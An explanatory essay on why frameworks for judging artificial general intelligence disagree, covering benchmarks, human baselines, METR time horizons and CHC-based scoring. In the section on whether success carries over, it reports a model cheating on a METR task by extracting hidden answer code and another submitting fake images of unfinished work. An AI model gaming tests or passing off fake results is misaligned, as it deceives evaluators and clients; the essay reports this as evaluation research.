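# Why frameworks for artificial general intelligence disagree about what AI systems lack

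## What these frameworks are and what they try to measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with broad ability comparable to a human's, rather than a program that does one job well, such as playing chess. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Other researchers listed things the model lacked. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, had been using Astra and told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that it had no creative spark.

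The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test. Several definitions and tests exist. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) observes that people who think AGI is here and people who think it is decades away often argue from overlapping evidence, and that competing ways of measuring AGI can give different verdicts on the same system. A capability framework is meant to make such a verdict checkable by providing a list or scale of abilities and a rule for judging whether a system has them.

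### Where the term came from

People described artificial general intelligence before they had a name for it, usually by example. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. A later informal test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was whether a machine could walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

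The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud at the University of Maryland. *Nanotechnology and International Security* warned that molecular-scale manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. Gubrud used the phrase for systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

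Shane Legg, an AI researcher, came up with the same term a few years later without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the provisional title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives the year as 2001. The book came out under Legg's title in 2007.

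Goertzel decided against "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, because it implied that everyone else's work was "weak" and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. "AGI" usefully echoed the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But Goertzel saw a drawback in the word "general", since every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

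The book's definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires an AGI to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and to learn to solve problems it didn't know about when its makers built it. A machine with no understanding of itself could meet Gubrud's definition but not this one.

For some years, only a small group used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel describes a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and a first full conference at the University of Memphis in 2008. The workshop convinced him that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. He wanted the conferences open to every technical approach because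 he thought earlier discussions of "human-level AI" had tied the goal too closely to particular methods.

Companies adopted the term gradually. A profile published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes Demis Hassabis onstage in San Francisco in August 2010, hesitating mid-sentence before saying "AGI". He founded DeepMind that year with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. OpenAI put its own definition in its 2018 charter, and in 2023 Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Musser, the term had guided trillions of dollars in investment by 2026.

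The meaning of AGI changed as more people began to discuss it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now talk about AGI mean superintelligence, or ability well beyond the human level, while others are really asking whether a machine is conscious. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed with him in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, but added that OpenAI still needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) call the result an "illusion of consensus", in which people assume they share a meaning because the word is familiar.

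### Scores, abilities and the words for them

A driving test illustrates most of the difficulties of measuring intelligence. An examiner watches a candidate drive on a few roads for perhaps forty minutes, notes the faults, and infers how the candidate will drive for years afterwards, including at night, in snow and in unfamiliar towns. The inference is usually sound. But a candidate who has rehearsed the local route may pass and then struggle elsewhere, and a good driver may fail from nerves.

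In a driving test, the fault sheet is the score, and the ability to drive safely is the *construct*, the psychologists' word for what a test's designers want to measure. The usual test in AI is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that researchers use to compare systems. A *battery* is a set of tests that together cover several abilities, as a licensing authority might combine a theory paper, an eyesight check and a drive.

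Developers train models on enormous quantities of text, and if that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, a high score may mostly reflect recall. Burnell and colleagues therefore want test items kept private and results independently audited. They also warn that even a test with unseen questions may measure other abilities as well as the one it targets. A reasoning test written in difficult prose, for example, also tests reading. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that a high benchmark score can establish strong performance "on that benchmark", but that any broader conclusion needs further argument.

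It also matters whether a test measures a model or a system. The *model* is the trained network, and the *system* is the model plus the memory, tools and software it works through. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, called its *context window*, so in a long task the earlier material eventually no longer fits. The *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test, determines what happens to that material and therefore what the model can still use.

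The choice of harness can change a model's score greatly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's results in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the first harness, where it carried forward only the notes it selected. Its best score was 99.9% in the second, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that the work could continue.

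To compare a percentage of this kind with human performance, researchers need a *human baseline*, which consists of a group of people who took the same test and the conditions under which they took it. Comparing an AI system with such a group on many abilities typically produces a *jagged* profile, far above human level in some places and below it in others. A pocket calculator is the extreme case, superhuman at arithmetic and useless for everything else. Modern systems are much broader, but Walsh still expected Astra to fail at some "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do."

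"General" needs to be defined as carefully as "intelligent". Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability. A calculator has a high level of ability but little generality, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything put to them in words. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, whether it can be trained for any task or only perform a predefined set, and whether it can handle material that was absent from its training. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

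### Four questions behind every framework

Johnson objected to OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" by asking which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions, and with what tools and memory. Anyone who designs a framework has to answer these questions, openly or by default, and decide how to combine many results into one verdict.

*What counts as the achievement?* The main answers point to what a system produces, to how it learns, or to the mechanism inside it.

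- Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which the company presented in 2023, grades systems by how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks.
- OpenAI's charter sets the bar at autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would compare a system with people on each, whatever method it uses to get its results.
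- Researchers who apply psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing, infer underlying abilities from the way scores on many tests rise and fall together.
- ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, defines AGI by learning, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, and to do so as efficiently as a human.
- Other researchers require particular machinery, such as an internal model of the world, lasting learning after release or the capacity to pursue goals; Goertzel took this line about an earlier OpenAI model in TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI*.
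- Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.
- Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the quarrel over the definition to conflicting values, and would have AI research pursue several specific goals in place of this one.

The frameworks differ in whom they compare AI systems with. "Human level" might mean the level of the average adult, a trained professional or the best person alive. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, arguing that many real tasks draw on knowledge that people acquire at school and finish developing as adults. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level of a game is the median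 number of actions taken by the players who completed that level, excluding those who did not. OpenAI's charter refers only to "humans" and does not specify whether a system should outperform the typical worker in an occupation or a good one.

*What may assist the system?* A test result means something different depending on which tools the system may use. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use and because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They admit that this awkwardly makes the intelligence credited to a model depend on the harness around it, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the score reflects its skill at searching rather than its memory. At a minimum, they require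 that human participants get the same tools. ARC Prize ran into this problem when it tested Astra in a third harness, which let the model write and run its own code. The people in its baseline had no such help, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

A framework can combine results by averaging them, which lets a great strength make up for a great weakness, or by requiring a minimum on every ability, which does not. Burnell and colleagues do some of each. Within a faculty, they would accept a simple aggregate of the scores on different tasks, though they think a statistical model of the underlying ability might be more informative. They keep the results for the ten faculties separate, and in their view a system that lags behind people in even one has failed to match the generality of human intelligence.

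## Judging AI by human performance and paid work

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* and OpenAI's charter both compare an AI system's work with people's work, without considering how the system produced it. Similarly, a driving examiner can assess a candidate without a theory of how the candidate's brain controls the car.

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a judge could tell a machine's written conversation from a person's. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) reject the test because people are easy to fool and modern language models already pass some versions of it. But they keep Turing's reasoning that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for the machine's effects on the world.

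Definitions that require a machine to have particular internal properties are hard to use. Scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a computer, so they can't establish whether a system meets a definition that requires it. A definition modelled on the brain may also exclude designs that work. Language models, for example, use transformers, a type of neural network that succeeded without learning the way humans do. The effects that worry people depend mostly on what a system produces. A translator loses work to a system whose translations clients accept, whether or not it understands either language.

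### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them.

1. *Capabilities, not processes.* A definition should describe what a system can accomplish, so an AGI need not be conscious or think as people do.
2. *Generality and performance.* Breadth is not enough if the work is poor. A model that attempts any programming task but often gets the code wrong falls short.
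3. *Cognitive and metacognitive tasks.* Physical skills add to a system's generality, but AGI does not require them. It does require metacognitive skills, such as learning something new or knowing when to ask for help.
4. *Potential, not deployment.* A system that could do a job counts, even if legal, social or safety concerns keep it out of use.
5. *Ecological validity.* Test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even where these are harder to score automatically.
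6. *The path, not a single endpoint.* A series of levels, like those for self-driving cars, lets people match each stage with its own tests and risks.

The framework is a grid that sorts AI systems by performance in its rows and by generality in its two columns. Narrow systems do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
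|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, a service in which people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
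| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures) | Not yet achieved; called artificial superintelligence |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. For example, a system's English prose is compared only with that of literate, fluent English speakers. A general system's level is a minimum, so a Competent AGI must perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks but may do far better on some.

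The general examples in the table date from 2023. In September of that year, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at a few things, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and factual accuracy. That made them Emerging AGI overall. The latest revision of the paper, from September 2025, renames level 4, originally "Virtuoso", and still marks Competent AGI as "not yet achieved". But it keeps the 2023 examples and assessment date, so it is of little use for judging the models of 2025. Mathematics would certainly no longer be rated only Emerging. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, an internal OpenAI model solved ten open mathematical problems in August 2026, with proofs that a computer can check step by step.

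Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark, so anyone making a new rating would have to decide which tasks make a system general and how many it must pass. In one place they require "most" tasks, and in another they expect the pass mark to be a very high percentage, though probably not 100%. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 70 tasks out of 100 would be a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but an Emerging AGI if the pass mark is 90.

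Morris and colleagues keep autonomy on a separate scale, because a system's ability limits how people can use it but does not determine how they will. At level 0, people do everything themselves. At level 1, the AI is a *tool* for minor sub-tasks, such as checking grammar. At level 2, it is a *consultant* that does substantial work when asked, such as summarising documents. At level 3, it is a *collaborator* that shares in setting goals and tasks. At level 4, it is an *expert* that leads the work while a person gives guidance, and at level 5, it is a fully autonomous *agent*. The paper pairs these with performance levels. Emerging AGI is probably enough for a consultant, while an agent probably needs Exceptional AGI or superintelligence.

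Less autonomy is sometimes better on this account. A learner driver, for example, has to practise in a car that does not drive itself, however good the self-driving software is. Autonomy also matches overall performance only loosely, since it may make sense to give an uneven system more freedom on the tasks it does best. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who had early access to GPT-6 Astra, found that it could work on a single complex job for days, according to 虎嗅网. This shows considerable autonomy, but it does not show that Astra performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks.

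### Breadth as a matter of degree

The grid has six rows for performance but only two columns for breadth. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Iason Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, object to this. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees, and that regulators need to know how general a system is before they can forecast its impact. A fault in a narrow system usually stays within one industry, whereas a fault in a general one can spread across many. They propose five steps above a null value, G.0:

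- G.1: one specific task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to closely related ones;
- G.2: a family of related tasks, such as board games;
- G.3: several domains that draw on different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones;
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains;
- G.5: the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

AlphaGo is at G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car is at G.2. The criticism is fair to the grid but less fair to the definition behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level, which is already a quantity, although they never divide it into steps.

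The five steps are also coarse and imprecise. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place both ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot from 2022, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model that could operate a web browser, at G.3. Only their separate ratings for autonomy, influence on the environment and complexity of goals show the improvement. The single step from "several domains" to "the majority" covers most of the progress that matters in debates about AGI in 2026. "Mastery" also has no percentile threshold, so two people could agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is at G.3 or G.4.

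### From the charter to real commissions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This definition relies on economic work, which economists already measure, rather than an open-ended list of cognitive tasks. It has mattered commercially because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft long attached consequences to AGI.

The charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so a system that did brilliant work under constant supervision could fail the charter's test but still count as Expert AGI for Morris and colleagues. The charter also requires systems to "outperform" people rather than just match them, and Morris and colleagues think this threshold corresponds best to their Exceptional level.

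Morris and colleagues also see gaps in the OpenAI charter's definition. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence have no clear economic value, even if they help to sell films or run companies. Counting economic value also suggests that a system must be in use, but law or custom might prevent a capable one from being used. The charter does not mention physical work, and Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI does not mean to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

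Testing whether AI can do "most economically valuable work" requires choosing a sample of that work. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval selects occupations partly by their weight in the economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think this is a mistake because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in eleven areas, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This selection is sensible for following the best models, but it cannot show whether a system meets the charter's definition, which refers to most valuable work rather than the work where AI is most useful. OpenAI reported no GDPval result that would help settle the question for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes (2026) noted in an October article on the model's test scores.

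The Remote Labor Index is closer to an ordinary commercial test. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article on the index, describes how it works. The researchers collected 240 real projects, together worth more than $144,000, from 358 verified freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, and each includes a client's brief and input files. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours to complete one. Human reviewers compare the AI's finished files with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects on which the reviewers judge the AI's work acceptable.

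The best system in October 2025, the agent Manus, scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported 41.3% for that model at high effort, and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

Better models account for only part of the rise. The July tests also used a better harness, in which a second AI agent, acting as a demanding client, opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent back faulty work. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

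Even 41.3% is well short of "most", and the work only has to be good enough for a client to accept, which is a lower standard than outperforming the professional. The projects also cover only work that a freelancer can do remotely from a written brief. By this measure, AI systems still lack the ability to carry a whole commission through to a usable result, including the drawings, models and recordings that the client ordered.

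Other tests of professional work give higher scores. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on tasks in investment banking, law and consulting that take several hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each averaged 65% of the marks on the scoring guides. But none of the six models Epoch tested the following month met the standard it expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

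Part of this gap comes from partial credit. A chart with clear labels, good colours and the wrong quantity on one axis might earn most of the marks on a scoring guide even though an editor would reject it. An average of 65% could come from a system that finishes two out of three jobs, or from one that makes a mistake in every job. An employer would find the first system far more useful.

### How long a task AI can finish

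METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes, which is usually much shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

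METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. The AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. In a simple form, the curve is

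p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The horizon therefore depends on how much reliability one demands. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to METR figures given in a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply that *k* is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach 90% reliability on tasks of about nine minutes, and 99% on tasks of about half a minute. METR publishes no 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The half-minute figure only illustrates how sharply the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

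Which horizon matters depends on how serious a failure would be. One success in ten attempts may be enough for a mathematician whose computer can check proofs automatically, but not for a company that wants its invoices paid. The 50% figure also combines different kinds of unreliability. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would not have helped with many of them.

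虎嗅网 gives GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, a tenfold drop. These figures are doubtful because the article appeared on 10 September 2026, about a week after Astra's release, and METR says that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. The 12-hour figure matches METR's estimate for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Ajeya Cotra of METR discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November update points to a much longer horizon for Astra. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in putting it at about a human work week, with the length of the longest tasks that leading models can complete doubling every 3.6 months. The 12-hour and 70-minute figures are best left out of any assessment of Astra, although a large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is normal.

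Estimates of horizons this long are uncertain for any model. METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks, because too few were that long. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small statistical choices also begin to matter when a model passes nearly every task. METR (2026) explained in March that one correction to its method cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

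For the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined abilities that could speed up AI research. METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Models did worse on the judgment tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to a choice such as which research question to pursue, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

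### Whether success carries over

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often treat METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. That conclusion follows only if success on METR's tasks carries over to other work. The main objection to judging AI by its output is that results alone do not show whether success will carry over, or why a system fails.

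Some of the evidence supports the objection. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people whose times set the human baseline had no background knowledge of them. Most jobs involve colleagues, partly stated goals and years of context. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. It expects time horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In the Remote Labor Index, the time a professional needed for a project did not predict whether it would be hard for an AI, according to 新智元.

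In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred them from scores on another index, not from METR's direct tests, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Given METR's own findings about messy work, a gap in that direction would be expected.

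A model can also get a good result by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. In the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model that it had not built properly, and a reviewer had to open the 3D file to discover this.

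Defenders of output tests can answer that the evaluators found these problems by examining the work more closely. They did not need a theory of machine understanding to recognise a fake image or a stolen answer. If success on tidy tasks does not carry over to messy ones, evaluators can test messy ones, which is why Morris and colleagues ask for realistic tasks and a benchmark that testers keep extending. A system that passes a broad and changing set of tasks may still fail at others, but they expect those failures to be too specialised to matter in practice. An examiner can also test learning by teaching the system an unfamiliar skill and seeing whether it improves.

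This answer is convincing for judging whether a system can do a particular job today. It takes more work than it first appears to, because careful inspection requires skill. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human reviewers with AI ones, the AI reviewers overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

Tests of paid work are weaker at explaining why AI systems fail. Claude Fable 5.2 fell short on nearly 59% of the Remote Labor Index. Possible causes include poor vision, losing a detail from the brief and not checking finished work. Researchers can learn something about the causes by changing the test conditions. The Center for AI Safety concluded that its critic agent turned extra spending into better work, which suggests that weak checking had been one of the problems. But the July tests introduced new models, larger budgets and the critic together, so researchers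 cannot tell how much each contributed. Separating the causes requires tests that isolate one ability at a time.

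## Judging AI by a list of human mental abilities

To test mental abilities one at a time, researchers need a list of them. Two frameworks take their lists from research on people, because human intelligence is the only kind that everyone agrees is general.

Burnell and colleagues draw on brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients as well as test scores. For example, a patient who can follow a conversation but remembers nothing of it an hour later gives psychologists a reason to treat holding information in mind and storing it as separate abilities. Burnell and colleagues want cognitive tests to complement trials on realistic work, and they still consider those trials essential before a system goes into use.

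### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, classifies human mental abilities. It is based on more than a century of test results and a statistical method called factor analysis, which groups tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. For example, people who score high on vocabulary tests usually also do well on general knowledge tests. The link between vocabulary and rotating shapes in the mind is weaker, so mental rotation belongs to a different group.

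The resulting map is a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top and broad abilities below it, such as visual processing, working memory and fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Each broad ability covers several narrow ones. Fluid reasoning includes induction, or working out a rule from examples, and visual processing includes spatial scanning, which people use to find a path through a maze.

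*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. It says that almost all major individual clinical intelligence tests have followed the theory's design, openly or implicitly, since around 2000. Co-author Kevin McGrew is a leading developer of the theory, so this assessment isn't neutral. The paper refers readers to the theory's critics but does not answer them.

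### An AGI score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, meaning the breadth and depth of that person's abilities. The comparison is with one person, not with the combined knowledge of all educated people. The definition leaves out physical skills and economic value. They point out that the iPhone has earned billions of dollars without being intelligent, so earnings are a poor sign of AGI. They use "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

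"A Definition of AGI" scores AI systems in ten domains, adapted from the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Each domain is worth ten points, and a system with full marks in all ten would meet the paper's definition of AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8 | 9 |
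| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Calculate the chance that a flight is overbooked | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards, and notice when it changes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Watch a long film and answer questions about it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall, two days later, which invented character is a botanist | 0 | 0 |
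| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Decide which flat pattern will not fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In people, fluid reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which might justify giving it more than ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues use equal weights because they are uncertain whether it has the same predictive power in AI systems.

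People do the grading by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task, give examples and often name an existing benchmark with a pass mark, but they supply no fixed dataset and no program to calculate the total. A high benchmark score usually isn't enough by itself, because a developer may have trained the model on similar questions. The researchers advise graders to reword questions or use new ones. Grading by hand lets people adopt better tests as they appear, but two careful graders could give the same system different scores.

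The pass marks also vary in strictness:

- Science is worth two points. A system earns both with top grades in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) on Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit. It could know no physics at all.
- Induction is worth four points, half for puzzles in words and half for the same kind of puzzle in pictures. The puzzles are Raven's matrices, in which the solver finds the missing piece of a pattern. A system must reach the 90th percentile of human scores for full marks, so nine out of ten people would not get them.
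- Avoiding hallucinations, or invented facts, is worth four points. The system's hallucination rate must be below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web search. On a literal reading, a model that cut its rate from 40% to 6% would gain nothing.

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Reasoning accounted for seven of those points, mathematics for six, and reading and writing for four. Another 12 came from vision, hearing and the working-memory tests that involve images or several senses, all areas where GPT-4 scored zero. The last point was for knowledge of popular culture and current affairs. GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 on memory storage, memory retrieval or speed.

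Hendrycks and colleagues consider the lack of long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. To test this kind of memory, a grader gives the system something to remember, such as a phone number, a 3,000-word story, a procedure for cleaning up data or a preference for the Oxford comma. After the equivalent of two days or a week of other experiences, the grader opens a new session and checks what the system remembers. Neither model had any appreciable ability to retain information this way. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia because the model has to learn the context again every time.

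Users can hide such a weakness by relying on a strength, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". A programmer might paste an entire codebase into a model's context window at the start of every session, so that the model seems to remember the project. A chatbot that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these workarounds create an illusion of general ability. They also argue that long context windows fail on tasks requiring days or weeks of accumulated information, but later systems have weakened this claim. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could work on a single complex job for days. The frameworks disagree about whether such aids should count as memory.

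The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave no scores for newer models, so there was no later score to compare with their October 2025 forecast that a system was unlikely to reach 100% within a year. The best models now would probably improve on at least one of GPT-5's zeros, its score for adaptation, the card-sorting task in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this task to the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, on which GPT-6 Astra has scored as high as 99.9%.

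### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues published their framework in March 2026. They thought that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. Their list has eight basic faculties:

- *perception*, or taking in information such as images, sound and text;
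- *generation*, or producing text, speech, movements and computer actions;
- *attention*, or focusing on what matters while staying alert to unexpected changes;
- *learning*, or gaining knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction;
- *memory*, or keeping information over time and discarding what is out of date;
- *reasoning*, or drawing valid conclusions;
- *metacognition*, or knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking;
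- *executive functions*, such as planning, resisting habitual responses and switching between tasks.

Two composite faculties, *problem solving* and *social cognition*, combine several basic ones. Negotiating a rent, for example, takes perception, memory, reasoning and planning.

To test an AI system, researchers first give it many tasks for each faculty. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people that the system outperforms on each faculty. These percentages make up the system's *cognitive profile*. A system that beats 620 of 1,000 people on attention would be at the 62nd percentile for that faculty.

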